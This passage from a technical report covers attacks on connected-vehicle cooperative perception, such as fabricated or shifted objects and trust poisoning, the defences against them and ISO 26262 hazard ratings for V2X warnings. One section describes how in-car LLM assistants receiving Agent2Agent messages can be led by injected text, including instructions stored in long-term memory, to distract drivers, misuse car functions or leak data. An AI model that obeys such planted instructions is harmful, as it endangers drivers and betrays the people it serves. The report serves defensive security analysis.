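The same study proposed a defence, CAD, in which the cars check one another. Each car divides the area around it into occupied, free and unknown space and shares the resulting map, which is about 10 kB. The receiver looks for places that one car marks as free and another as occupied. It then merges the maps and compares them with the detected objects. An object in space that honest cars measured as free is probably fake, and a solid shape on the road with no detected object around it suggests that an attacker removed one from the data. The whole process takes 92 ms.

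Zhang, Jin and colleagues report that CAD detected 91.5% of attacks in simulation, with 3% false positives. The detection rates they give for each type of attack are lower, at 81 to 84%. These rates are calculated over all scenarios, including those in which the attack failed, which may explain much of the gap. On the Mcity recordings, CAD detected 85.3% of anomalies, with 2.6% false positives.

Its alarms there came an average of 1.5 s before the collision or hard braking. At 50 km/h, that is just enough time for automatic braking to stop the car, but a driver who takes 1.5 s to react would not yet have begun to brake.

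Most false alarms concerned real objects whose positions the detector had got wrong, so they were still of some use. But the false positive rate was about 12 percentage points higher for pedestrians than for vehicles, because small errors in the maps matter more for small objects. On a real road, where attacks are rare, even a 3% false positive rate would make nearly all alarms false, so a receiver can't brake or discard data every time one occurs.

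CAD works only if at least one honest car can see the area being checked. In the simulated data, honest cars' maps covered 95.6% of the area within 30 m of the victim. At the junction with the parked van, however, only the roadside camera covers the relevant area. A compromised roadside unit could supply a false object list and a matching false map.

### Small shifts that defences miss: the 2026 study

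*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes an attack that shifts the apparent position of a real, visible car by at most half a metre per frame. This leaves a smaller contradiction for a defence to find than inventing or removing a whole car would. The attacker again controls one feature-sharing car and has a copy of the detection model, but doesn't know how the victim's software tracks objects, predicts their movement or plans a path.

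The error grows during tracking and prediction. Over three frames, the shifts cause a tracking error of about 1.4 m. The prediction software then projects the false sideways movement forward, putting the predicted path about 3 to 5 m from the true one on average. A car staying in its lane can therefore appear to be cutting in. Shifts in the other direction can make an obstacle in the victim's lane appear to be out of the way.

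The team first measured danger on logged traffic, where the victim couldn't react. They counted a case as dangerous if the two cars were predicted to come within 3 m of each other, reasoning that this would trigger emergency braking. Between 19 and 50% of simulated cases met this criterion, depending on the detection model and the attacker's knowledge. On recordings of real traffic, only 7 to 11% did. The paper's summary gives the 50% figure, but the 7 to 11% range is probably a better guide to what an attacker could achieve on a road.

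They then ran 22 tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a victim vehicle that perceived, planned and drove in real time. In 9 of 12 tests on a clear road, it braked for a car that wasn't cutting in, losing 52% of its speed within a second on average. In 4 of 10 tests with a stopped car partly blocking the lane, its decision to brake came later than it should have. The time to collision fell from 2.6 s to less than 1.5 s, and in the worst case to 0.1 s at 22 km/h. These samples are small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 9-in-12 result is wide, from about 43% to 95%.

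The next table shows how often four defences detected the attack when set to raise false alarms in 5% of clean cases. Random guessing at that rate would detect about 5% of attacks.

| Defence | What it examines | Caught on simulated data | Caught on real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | Conflicts between free and occupied space | 5–13% | 6–7% |
| LUCIA | Differences across the whole feature map | 5–9% | 4% |
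| MADE | Features that others' data can't explain | 7–8% | 6% |
| PoseGuard (the team's own) | Features around each object that affects driving | 58–84% | 49–53% |

CAD misses the attack because a car shifted by half a metre still overlaps most of its true position, so the conflict is too small to raise an alarm. LUCIA averages over some 140,000 locations, and the attack changes only about 50 of them. Two other defences, ROBOSAC and MATE, caught no more than 5% of attacks in tests on single frames. CAD did better with larger shifts of 0.5 to 2 m, detecting 47 to 73% on simulated data but only 22% on real recordings.

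PoseGuard is clearly better and raised an alarm in all 22 driving tests, but it relies on detecting how the attacker amplifies false features to outweigh those from honest cars. Without amplification, the single-frame attack still worked in 42 to 68% of simulated cases, down from 75 to 94%, and PoseGuard caught only 9 to 15%. An attacker willing to fail more often could therefore avoid detection most of the time.

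### Weaker preconditions and a new target

Both studies mostly assume that the attacker has a copy of the victim's detection model, but having one is becoming less important. In one test by Zhang, Zhang and Mao, an attacker trained on one model succeeded in 87.5% of cases against a car with a different one. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) describes attacks that need no access to the victim's model and that the attacker can generate in real time. Carmakers therefore shouldn't rely on keeping their models secret.

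These attacks build on a method that places false objects in the victim's blind spots. Zhang, Zhang and Mao consider blind-spot attacks stealthy but mostly harmless, since the errors tend to lie far from the victim, more than 20 m away in their example. The pedestrian service is an exception because it is meant to report what is behind a parked van, where the blind spot can begin a metre from the car's path.

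Defences that track a sender's behaviour over time also have trouble with brief attacks. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) tested two such defences, LUCIA and MATE, against senders that falsified one to three objects for a few frames. Both scored between 0.47 and 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

Attackers can also target the defences themselves. Most defences treat a car that disagrees with the others as dishonest. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents physical objects designed so that lidar detects them from some directions and misses them from others. An honest car on a side where lidar misses the object doesn't report it, but the other cars do, so the defence flags the honest car. On existing datasets, defences flagged or suppressed the targeted car in up to 88%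 of scenarios, and average precision fell by up to 6 percentage points. The attacker sends no messages, but needs detailed knowledge of the detection model and the defence to design the object. So far, the physical prototypes have confirmed only how the object appears to a real lidar.

### Assistants that accept messages from other agents

Some cars now have a voice assistant built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Stappen and colleagues, at BMW Group Research and the Technical University of Munich, list examples from BMW, Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz. These assistants can already operate the climate control, windows and lights, and contact outside services. Increasingly, those services are AI agents too.

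Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google introduced in April 2025, standardises these exchanges. Each agent publishes a card that describes its abilities, and one agent can then send another a task and receive the result. According to *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026), A2A uses established web standards to authenticate the two agents to each other. This lets a restaurant's booking agent prove that it belongs to the restaurant.

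A2A can't prove that a message is harmless. Stappen and colleagues point out that it authenticates the sender and leaves all checking of content to the receiver. V2X signatures leave the same gap, but a V2X message has fixed fields, so a false one can at worst misinform the receiver about traffic. An A2A message can contain any text, and the protocol doesn't distinguish between instructions from a person and those from another agent. The assistant may therefore treat a sentence in a traffic update as a request from the driver and carry it out.

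The analysis starts with the people who could be harmed. For the driver, it lists seven things to protect, including physical health, peace of mind, privacy and money. An agent might send a false warning that the engine is about to fail, or get the assistant to bombard the driver with questions on a motorway or run the heating at full power until the battery is empty. Distraction is the most direct danger to life, and the team cites research that found it can last up to 27 seconds after a voice interaction ends. At 100 km/h, a car travels 750 m in that time.

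Malicious text can take effect some time after it reaches the assistant. The team separates the route by which the text arrives from the event that activates it. An attacker could put a false instruction into the assistant's long-term memory, where it stays until an ordinary question from the driver retrieves it. A security test that checks only the assistant's immediate reply would miss this. The office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot has already had such a flaw, in which an email with hidden instructions could stay in the inbox until a harmless question from the user caused the assistant to read it.

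The team released a tool that searches a system diagram for such routes, but it treats every link as equally easy to exploit, and the team has not validated it on production systems. *A2ABreak* (2026) observes that the protocol's own security had received almost no systematic analysis.

How much harm an assistant can do depends on what it is connected to. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (2025) describes a design in which the personal agent passes the user's goals to the driving software but neither proposes nor approves manoeuvres. If a carmaker follows this design, a manipulated assistant can mainly distract the driver, misuse comfort functions, set bad destinations and leak data. If the assistant can also pass on hazard reports that make the car slow down, those reports need the same scrutiny as reports from a roadside unit.

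### How realistic the attacks are

The attacker's main obstacle is gaining control of a station with valid keys, which they can use only until an authority revokes its certificates. They need little else to send a false hard-braking message or report an invented pedestrian, and these simplest attacks apply to current message formats. Attacks on features require more, including a receiver that accepts features. Today's standard messages don't carry features, so these attacks, the most technically impressive, concern future products.

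Neither data-fabrication study fed false data to a moving car on a road. Both used open-source research models, and manufacturers may have undisclosed defences. An attack also needs the right traffic, such as a car in the next lane at the right distance. Of 120 simulated scenarios, 102 passed Zhang, Zhang and Mao's filter for suitable test cases, but there would be fewer chances to attack in real traffic with few connected cars.

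Evidence of how defences perform on the road is also recent. In 2025, the French research institute IRT SystemX announced what it calls the first demonstration on a real vehicle of software that detects malicious V2X content (*Demonstrate the resilience of mobility services on a real vehicle*). It developed the software with partners including Renault's Ampere.

No confirmed attack on a deployed V2X service appears to be publicly known as of December 2026. This is weak evidence of safety, because few cars yet act on V2X messages and an attacker has little to gain. An isolated false warning from an attacker would also look like an ordinary false alarm, so drivers and operators might never investigate it.

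The closest reported event involves ordinary electronic road signs. Dataminr's *Alleged root level compromise of DGT traffic signage* describes a July 2026 forum post in which someone claimed full control of 38 signs belonging to Spain's traffic authority, and a separate photograph of a defaced sign. Nobody has independently confirmed the claim. Drivers can recognise a vandalised sign and ignore it, but similar control of a roadside V2X unit could let an intruder send false messages with valid signatures.

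## How to rate the hazard of a wrong message

A dirty lens or an attacker with access to a roadside unit can put the same false pedestrian into a message, and the receiving car responds the same way in either case. Engineers therefore rate the danger of the car's response before they work on the causes. ISO 26262 sets out a procedure for this, the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). It produces safety goals, such as avoiding unintended braking, and assigns each one an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). The ASIL determines how rigorously engineers must develop and test every part that could violate the goal. The levels run from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. Below A is QM, where ordinary quality management is enough.

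5GAA's *Safety Treatment in Connected and Automated Driving Functions Report* (2021), which rates the hard-braking warning, is probably the fullest public example of a hazard rating for a V2X service. 5GAA calls several of its ratings indicative, but the report gives enough detail for a reader to follow the reasoning and find an error in it.

### From a function to its failures

The analyst first defines the function and draws a boundary around the equipment that performs it. ISO 26262 assumes that this boundary lies within one vehicle, but 5GAA had to draw it around two because one car detects the hard braking and another acts on it. 5GAA defined two versions of the function. In the first, the receiving car only warns its driver. In the second, it also applies the brakes if the driver reacts too late or too gently.

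The definition should describe what the car does, such as "The car slows down when a vehicle ahead brakes hard." A definition like "The radio delivers event messages" isn't usable, because nobody can judge how badly a lost message might hurt someone without knowing what the car would have done with it.

Next, the analyst uses HAZOP, a technique from the chemical industry, to look for ways the function could fail. The analyst applies a set of guide words, each of which negates or distorts the function in a different way. These are the main results for the hard-braking message, with the guide words in plain English.

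| Guide word | Failure | Possible result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Not sent | The sender transmits nothing, or the receiver can't process the message | The driver notices the braking late and hits the vehicle in front |
| Wrong content | The message puts a distant braking car in the receiver's lane | The driver brakes hard for no reason and the car behind hits them |
| Wrong content | A traffic-jam message carries the code for hard braking | The same |
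| Sent without cause | The sender isn't braking | The same |
| Late | The message arrives after the driver can already see the braking | As if nobody had sent it |

The traffic-jam case is plausible because, as 5GAA points out, the two European messages have nearly the same format and differ mainly in the cause code, the number that identifies the type of hazard. Corrupting that number could turn a routine notice into an order to brake. If other fields are corrupted so that the message lacks a position or identifies its sender as a pedestrian, the receiver may reject it, and the driver would miss a genuine warning.

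In 5GAA's list, 12 of the 21 rows are still marked "to be completed", so anyone who reuses the list has to finish it first. One of these rows covers a wrong detection time, which makes an old message look current.

A failure is only dangerous in some driving situations, so the analyst has to describe those too. 5GAA chose a busy highway in good weather, with traffic at 60 mph or more and a mixture of cars with and without V2X. The drivers are alert, and the driver of the receiving car has had such a warning before. A complete HARA would repeat the analysis for other situations, such as ice, lane changes and country roads, and the safety goal would take the highest resulting ASIL.

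### Severity, exposure and controllability

The analyst then gives each combination of failure and situation three ratings. Severity (S) is how badly people would be hurt, exposure (E) is how common the driving situation is, and controllability (C) is how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm. The table paraphrases the classes in ISO 26262.

| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
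|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year | At least 99% avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year | 90 to 99% avoid it |
| 3 | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | Monthly, or 1 to 10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% avoid it |
| 4 | – | Nearly every drive, or over 10% of driving time | – |

Exposure measures how common the situation in which a fault is dangerous is, not how often the fault occurs. A fault that happened once in a century would still get E4 if that situation filled a tenth of driving time. Engineers later set numerical limits on how often the fault may occur.

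The analyst also has to rate the function as though it had no protective checks. 5GAA rates a car that accepts the message without checking it against the car's own radar data, because that check is part of the safety concept, which engineers design after the rating. A carmaker therefore can't lower the hazard rating by citing its plausibility check and then develop that check to a low standard.

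ISO 26262 provides a table for reading off the ASIL. This is the part of it that the examples here need.

| Severity and exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2, E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S3, E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S2, E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S3, E2 | QM | A | B |
| S1, E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2, E4 | A | B | C |
| S3, E4 | B | C | D |

A simple way to remember how the ratings determine the ASIL is to add the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Changing any rating by one class therefore moves the ASIL by one level, and each rating is partly a matter of judgement.

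### Why a false warning rates higher than a missed one

5GAA's ratings for the hard-braking warning differ widely between failures.

| Failure | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning missed or late | S2–S3 | E1–E2 | C3 | QM to B |
| Real braking reported in the wrong place | S2–S3 | E1–E2 | C3 | QM to B |
| Warning sent without cause | S2–S3 | E4 | C3 | C to D |
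| Traffic-jam message read as hard braking, driver brakes | S2 | E4 | C2 | B |
| Traffic-jam message read as hard braking, car brakes | S2 | E4 | C3 | C |

Severity and controllability are the same for a missed warning and a false one, since in both cases one car runs into the back of another on a highway and most drivers can't prevent it. Only exposure differs. A missed warning can hurt someone only if a vehicle ahead brakes hard, which 5GAA assumes happens to a driver a few times a year at most. A false warning can create an emergency whenever a driver is on a fast road with a car close behind, and drivers spend more than a tenth of their time in that situation, according to 5GAA.

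The two exposure ratings also measure different things. A receiver can be broken for months without anyone noticing, and the fault does no harm until there is an emergency, so the analyst counts how often emergencies occur. A false warning can come at any moment, so the analyst estimates the share of driving time during which one would be dangerous.

The same reasoning applies to the two kinds of wrong content. A wrong position can only occur in a real hard-braking message, which is rare, while a wrong cause code can occur in a traffic-jam message, which cars receive all the time.

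5GAA supports its E4 rating for the cause-code case with a rough calculation. In Great Britain, cars cover 65% of their miles on motorways and A roads, and 82% of cars on motorways exceed 60 mph. On German motorways, drivers following another car keep a gap of less than 0.9 s 41% of the time. The product of these figures is about 22%. 5GAA then multiplies this by an unknown factor, apparently the share of time a car spends following another, and concludes that the result is probably above 10%.

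This holds only if the unknown factor is at least 46%. The estimate also includes urban A roads, where few cars reach 60 mph. Without them, the factor would have to be about 60%. It may well be that high on a busy road, but averaged over all driving, E3 seems about as defensible as E4.

The last step is to write the safety goals. 5GAA wrote one goal to avoid or mitigate unintended braking when there are vehicles behind, and another to avoid or mitigate a failure to brake when the car should. The two goals conflict, since a receiver that waits for confirmation will brake less often without cause but will also react later to real emergencies. *Safety Treatment in V2X Applications* (2021), a shorter 5GAA white paper, rates the goal about unintended braking higher, at ASIL B or above when the driver acts on the message and ASIL C or above when the car does. It rates the goal of braking when necessary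 at QM to ASIL B.

### The crash calculation

5GAA rated the severity of the cause-code error by calculating what would happen on the road. In its scenario, three cars drive in a line at 60 mph (88 ft/s), 0.9 s (79.2 ft) apart. The leading car sends a hard-braking message because of a fault but keeps driving normally. The second car receives the message and warns its driver. The third car has no V2X.

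The warned driver starts to brake 1.5 s after the message, which allows 0.125 s for the radio and software and 1.375 s for the driver to react. The driver of the third car has no warning until the brake lights ahead come on, and then takes 1.375 s to react. Both cars slow at 15 ft/s² (4.6 m/s²), the deceleration an average driver achieves.

From 88 ft/s, each car needs 258 ft to stop. The third car would come to rest 42 ft beyond the warned car, so they collide. 5GAA takes the place where the warned car would finally stop and calculates the third car's speed on reaching it. The third car has 216.2 ft in which to brake:

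speed² = 88² − 2 × 15 × 216.2, so speed ≈ 35.4 ft/s, or about 39 km/h.

This treats the warned car as already stationary, but it wouldn't stop until 7.4 s after the message. The third car would reach the stopping place after 6.4 s, so the two must have collided before then, while both were moving. The table shows the motion of the two cars step by step.

| Time after the message | Speed of the warned car | Speed of the car behind | Gap |
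|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s (warned driver brakes) | 88 ft/s | 88 ft/s | 79.2 ft |
| 2.875 s (driver behind brakes) | 67.4 ft/s | 88 ft/s | 65.0 ft |
| 6.03 s (collision) | 20.1 ft/s | 40.7 ft/s | 0 |

The closing speed is 20.6 ft/s, or 22.6 km/h, which is little more than half the speed 5GAA used. Once both cars are braking equally hard, the difference between their speeds stays constant and equals the deceleration multiplied by the second driver's delay (15 ft/s² × 1.375 s). The closing speed would therefore be the same at 50 or 70 mph, as long as the cars collide before the one in front has stopped.

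5GAA took its S2 rating from an earlier edition of *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023) by SAE, an association of vehicle engineers. If a rear-end collision at 22.6 km/h belongs in S1 instead, the ASIL falls by one level, or by two if the exposure is also E3.

| Who brakes | S2, E4 (5GAA) | S1, E4 | S1, E3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver (C2) | B | A | QM |
| The car (C3) | C | B | A |

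However, the correction doesn't really change the rating for a car that brakes by itself. 5GAA changed only the controllability rating for that case, but an automatic emergency braking system usually brakes harder than an average driver. If the warned car slows at 7 m/s² and the driver behind brakes just as hard after the same delay, they collide at about 35 km/h. If the driver behind manages only 4.6 m/s² (15 ft/s²), the closing speed is about 48 km/h. S2 and ASIL C are therefore reasonable for hard automatic braking, even though the original calculation was wrong.

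The rating also depends on the type of vehicle behind the warned car and the proportion of cars that are equipped. A truck behind the warned car would make the injuries worse, but trucks follow less often than cars do, so severity rises while exposure falls. If every car in the line received the false message and every driver reacted the same way, they would all slow down together and nobody would crash. The danger is greatest for an equipped car among unequipped ones, which is the position of nearly every V2X car on the road today.

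### Do warnings need an ASIL at all?

The chipmaker Autotalks is much less strict about warnings. In *Functional Safety for Enabling Present and Future V2X Use-Cases*, it states that a system that only alerts the driver needs no functional safety treatment and that QM is sufficient. It assigns ASILs only when V2X influences the car's movement. In those cases, it rates a false alarm about hard braking ahead as S3, E4 and C1, which gives ASIL B, and a missed vehicle at a left turn as S3, E1 and C3, which gives ASIL A.

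Autotalks doesn't give severity, exposure and controllability ratings for alert-only systems, so readers have to infer which ratings would justify its claim. 5GAA's driving situation is rated E4 and S2, where even the mildest controllability class, C1, gives ASIL A. To reach QM, an analyst would have to combine C1 with S1, argue for a lower exposure, or treat false warnings as a nuisance that practically every driver can handle.

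The disagreement is about the driver's role. Drivers are a safeguard against a wrong message if they check the warning against what they can see before they act, though a driver behind a truck has little to check it against. 5GAA instead treats the driver as part of the control loop. In its hypothetical example, a voice tells the driver to brake hard, and 5GAA expects that drivers who have learned to trust the system will mostly obey.

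Experiments with false brake lights offer some evidence of how drivers react to a wrong warning. In two older American studies that 5GAA cites, researchers lit the brake lights of a car that wasn't slowing down. Up to 54.8% of the drivers behind braked in one study and up to 84% in the other. *Initial On-Road Evaluation of Candidate Rear Lighting Configurations* (2009) describes a later test by NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, using a modified Cadillac in ordinary traffic. Of 118 drivers shown normal brake lights, 25% braked, compared with 39% of 114 shown brighter, flashing ones. Among the few who were looking away when the lights came on, 21% of 14 braked for the normal lights and 64% of 11 for the flashing ones. Hard braking and swerving were rare, and none of the reactions led to a near-crash.

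Warnings about unseen dangers seem to produce a stronger response. The Federal Highway Administration's *The Effects of In-Vehicle and Infrastructure-Based Collision Warnings at Signalized Intersections* (2009) reviews earlier road and simulator experiments in which drivers received a conspicuous warning that someone was about to run a red light. Between 64% and 90% of them slowed enough to avoid a hypothetical collision.

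Many drivers therefore do act on a false signal, and Autotalks' blanket claim looks too strong. But briefly touching the brake wouldn't cause the crash that 5GAA calculated. While the warned driver brakes at 15 ft/s², the gap behind them shrinks by an average of 20.6 ft per second. If the gap starts at 79.2 ft, they can brake for about 3.8 s and release the pedal without being hit, provided the driver behind reacts as assumed. This is why 5GAA chose C2 for the driver, reasoning that most people would notice that the car ahead wasn't slowing and ease off.

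The rating therefore depends on the share of drivers who keep braking hard for about 4 s after a false V2X warning. It is C2 if that share is below 10% and C1 if it is below 1%. None of these experiments measured the share. A driving simulator experiment could, and a carmaker that wants to claim QM for a warning should probably run one with its own display and sounds. The truck example should be tested separately, because a driver who sees that the truck ahead isn't braking may conclude either that the warning is false or that the truck driver hasn't noticed the danger yet.

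A driver who avoids a collision can still cause one further back. *Augmented Driver Behavior Models for High-Fidelity Simulation Study of Crash Detection Algorithms* (2022) notes that sudden braking in response to a collision warning can force the following vehicles to brake hard too. 5GAA makes the same point about long lines of traffic, where a brief slowdown grows as it travels backwards.

Until someone has better data, QM seems defensible for an icon that shows a hazard well ahead. A warning to brake hard should start at ASIL B, and a carmaker could lower the rating to ASIL A if the impact speed justifies severity class S1.

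Disagreements like this matter in practice because the sender and the receiver usually come from different companies. 5GAA thinks it unlikely that engineers at the two companies, working separately, would choose the same ASIL. It also concludes that a component serving several V2X functions must meet the highest ASIL among them. A radio unit that supports both an informational icon and automatic braking therefore can't keep the icon's QM rating.

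### A shorter method

A full HARA needs a team of specialists to examine every malfunction in every relevant situation, which is a lot of work for a service that is still an idea. 5GAA's *Safety Treatment in Connected and Automated Driving Functions phase 2* (2025) offers a quick version that reuses earlier analyses.

The analyst briefly describes what the service does to the vehicle, which equipment does it, and where the service operates. They then look for a service that has already been rated and has the same effect on the vehicle. Similar functions have similar malfunctions and therefore similar hazards, so the analyst can reuse that service's list of hazards. Its ratings carry over less easily because they depend on where the service operates. If the service is a component of a larger function, such as a shared list of objects that feeds automatic braking, it inherits the larger function's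 ASIL. Engineers may be able to lower that level by dividing the safety requirement among independent components.

5GAA's worked example is automated valet parking, in which a garage's computer steers an empty car to a parking space. An earlier analysis had covered remote driving on public roads, in which an operator at a control centre steers the car. In both services the car follows a path set from outside the vehicle, so they share the hazard that it follows the wrong path. For remote driving, 5GAA had rated this hazard between B and D.

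The garage is a milder environment because the car travels at no more than 10 km/h and carries nobody. 5GAA assigned E4 because pedestrians are present during every drive, S2 because a low-speed impact can still injure a pedestrian severely, and C2 because between 90 and 99% of pedestrians could get out of the way. The result is ASIL B. 5GAA says the method gives a first, rough estimate, and a carmaker would still need the full procedure before selling the service.

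### Rating the roadside camera

The quick method works well for the roadside camera. A roadside unit reports a pedestrian, and the car slows. The equipment includes everything from the camera and its detector to the receiving car's brakes. The service operates on town streets at up to 50 km/h, with parked vehicles and close traffic. At the vehicle level, this is the same function as in the hard-braking example, since the car slows for a danger it can't see. It therefore has the same two hazards, which are that the car may brake without a reason or fail to brake when it should.

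In the first case, a false pedestrian, the detector misclassifies a litter bin as a person, and the car brakes at 7 m/s² with another car 0.9 s (12.5 m) behind. If the driver behind takes 1.375 s to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars collide at about 35 km/h, just as the front car comes to a stop. The closing speed is the same as on the highway, so the lower speed limit doesn't reduce the hazard. Close following is common in towns, which justifies E4 once many junctions have cameras.

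| Failure | What the car does | Ratings | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| False pedestrian | Warns the driver, who may brake hard | S2, E4, C2 | B |
| False pedestrian | Brakes at 7 m/s² | S2, E4, C3 | C |
| False pedestrian | Brakes at no more than 3.5 m/s² | S1, E4, C2 | A |
| Hidden pedestrian missed or reported late | Continues at 50 km/h | S3, E1–E2, C3 | A to B |

These ratings are estimates, and another analyst could reasonably move some of them by a class. The third row shows the benefit of limiting the braking force. At 3.5 m/s², a driver behind who reacts after 1.375 s and brakes at 7 m/s² stays about 6 m clear. Autotalks proposes the same limit for side collisions at junctions, but it assumes a collision would be life-threatening and so arrives at ASIL B. It also warns that false braking would need a stricter level than B without a deceleration limit.

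Gentle braking still protects the pedestrian if the car's own camera can take over. In the earlier example, the message arrives when the car is 30 m away, and the pedestrian emerges from behind the van a second later. A car that starts to slow at 3.5 m/s² half a second after the message, and brakes at 7 m/s² half a second after its own camera detects the pedestrian, stops about 3 m short. Without the message, the car would hit the pedestrian at about 29 km/h. If a fault could disable the braking limit, the car might brake at full force for a litter bin, so the component that enforces the limit has to meet ASIL C.

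The missed pedestrian is rated S3 because a car at town speed can kill someone, whereas the valet-parking car moves at 10 km/h or less. It is rated C3 because hardly any driver can avoid a person who steps out a few metres ahead. The exposure rating is more open to question. Valet parking got E4 because a car on the wrong path endangers any pedestrian nearby, while a missed message matters only when someone steps out from behind an obstacle. That may happen to an average driver a few times a year, but a bus driver who passes the same school every day could face it monthly, which would mean E3 and ASIL C. Under ISO 26262, analysts must not define situations so narrowly that the ASIL comes out too low, so an operator who installs the camera because people often step out there can hardly claim that the situation is rare.

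A position error, such as the tilted camera's, can cause either hazard. People stand at kerbs all day, so an error that places one of them in the road has the same high exposure as a false pedestrian. The wrong cause code is similar, because it turns common traffic-jam messages into emergencies.

Research on these services has concentrated on missed hazards. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) simulated automatic braking for vehicles approaching from behind an obstruction. Braking in response to a V2X message 2 s before the predicted collision prevented the crash in every case tested. The study left the frequency and consequences of false braking for future work, although false braking is rated the greater hazard here if the car brakes hard.

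The camera's ASIL covers only malfunctions. A detector can mistake a litter bin for a pedestrian without malfunctioning, and that error falls under ISO 21448, which doesn't assign ASILs. The collision is the same as one caused by a malfunction, so the analyst can reuse the driving situations and the estimates of injury and controllability, but meeting ASIL C in the electronics won't make the detector more accurate.

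Exposure ratings are also much less meaningful when the cause is an attack, because an intruder can wait for the rare situation to occur. The low rating for a missed pedestrian therefore does not justify weaker protection for the unit.

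## Turning safety goals into numerical limits

The company that supplies the roadside camera or the radio can do little with a goal such as "avoid unintended braking". It needs to know how late a message may arrive, how far off a position may be, how often the service may be down, and how often it may cause a dangerous false action. The limits on time and position come from the geometry of the possible crash. The limit on false actions comes from the hazard rating and is the hardest for a learned component to meet.

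### Working back from the crash

In the roadside-camera example, a car at 50 km/h whose software brakes within half a second stops in about 21 m. If the camera records the pedestrian when the car is 30 m away, the car has 9 m to spare, which it covers in 0.67 s. All delays between the image and the receiver must fit into that time. If the detector takes 0.15 s and the radio 0.05 s, 0.47 s remains. At ten messages a second, that allows for at most four lost messages in a row.

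The limits depend strongly on speed. At 60 km/h the same car needs 28 m to stop, so the spare time shrinks to 0.11 s, which is less than the detector alone uses. The operator would then have to detect pedestrians earlier or restrict the service to slower streets.

The position limit comes from the same scene. The software brakes if it expects the pedestrian to enter the car's path before the rear of the car has passed, 2.48 s later. Someone walking at 1.5 m/s covers 3.7 m in that time, and this pedestrian is 2.5 m from the path. The errors that make the pedestrian seem farther away must therefore total less than about 1.2 m:

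position error + 1.5 m/s × uncorrected delay < 1.2 m

An uncorrected delay of 0.3 s uses up 0.45 m and leaves just under 0.8 m for the camera, so the tilted pole's 1 m error was harmless on its own but not when combined with the delay. Nobody can therefore set a position limit for the camera's installer without deciding how much delay the other suppliers may cause.

### How old a message can get

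Suppose a sender broadcasts at a fixed interval T and each message takes a time L to arrive. If k messages in a row are lost, Wu and colleagues calculate that the age of the receiver's information reaches at least

kT + L

This is the age when the last lost message should have arrived. The information keeps ageing until the next message arrives, up to one interval later, so the age peaks at (k + 1)T + L. The table uses T = 0.1 s and L = 0.05 s.

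| Age budget | Losses needed by the formula kT + L | Losses needed if the peak counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 3 | 2 |
| 0.5 s | 5 | 4 |
| 1.0 s | 10 | 9 |

In each row, the age peaks 0.05 s above the budget. Wu and colleagues use the lower bound because they want faults that are certain to breach a budget. A designer who wants to stay within the budget should use the peak, which allows only one lost message at 0.3 s.

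L has to include every delay after the measurement. With 0.15 s for the detector and 0.05 s for the radio, L is 0.2 s, and a single lost message raises the age of the roadside camera's information to 0.4 s. Broadcasting more often helps only if there is new data to send. In *Age of Information Under DCC Rate Constraints for V2I Broadcast*, AlSaqabi (2026) calculates average ages of 2 ms or less for roadside units that transmit up to about 2,000 times a second, but assumes that the unit always has fresh data, whereas a camera that takes ten images a second has new data only every 0.1 s.

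How often losses breach a budget depends on whether they cluster. If each message has an independent 10% chance of being lost, a run of three or more losses starts about every two minutes, a run of five or more about every three hours, and a run of ten or more about every 35 years. But a truck that blocks the signal for one second removes ten messages in a row. Real losses cluster like this, so an average loss rate is a poor guide to age.

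The interval between messages also grows in heavy traffic, because when many cars share a radio channel, each has to transmit less often to prevent messages from colliding. Toghi, Saifuddin and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Distributed Congestion Control in Cellular Vehicle-to-everything Networks*, simulated the rule in SAE J2945/1, the American standard for vehicle-to-vehicle safety messages. In their set-up, a car sends a message every 100 ms when up to 25 other cars are within 100 m. With more than 25, the interval rises in proportion to their number, up to 600 ms.

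With L = 0.05 s, 63 neighbours are therefore enough to exceed a 0.3 s budget even if no messages are lost, and 113 are enough to exceed 0.5 s. Toghi and colleagues' medium-density urban scenario, on a 12-lane road, has about 67 vehicles within that distance, and their high-density scenario has about 133.

As a safeguard, the rule requires a car to transmit early if its neighbours' estimate of its position would otherwise be wrong by more than 0.5 m. If the neighbours assume constant speed, their estimate for a car braking at 7 m/s² reaches that error after 0.38 s. Limiting position error seems better than limiting message age alone, since a message 0.6 s old about a stationary car does no harm.

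Whether the warning arrives at all also matters more than a delay of a few tenths of a second. Wu and colleagues simulated a variant of the hard-braking example in which the leading car is beyond the third vehicle's radio range. When the middle vehicle relayed the warning, the third vehicle braked 1.5 s after the leader and had no collisions in ten runs. Without the relay, it braked after 3.5 s and crashed in seven of ten.

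### Budgets for particular warnings

Wu and colleagues use these limits for six common functions.

| Function | Age of signal message | Age of awareness message | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-light violation warning | 1.0 s | – | – |
| Speed advice for green lights | 1.0 s | – | – |
| Crossing-traffic warning at junctions | – | 0.5 s | 1.5 m |
| Left-turn warning | 1.0 s | 0.5 s | 1.5 m |
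| Forward-collision warning | – | 0.3 s | 1.5 m |
| Hard-braking warning | – | 0.3 s | – |

The table cites SAE J2945/1, but the standard can hardly be the source of every number. SAE (2026) describes J2945/1 as covering communication between light vehicles, so a limit on the age of a traffic-light message from a roadside unit would fall outside its scope. The standard's congestion rule also permits longer gaps between messages than the 0.3 s and 0.5 s budgets allow.

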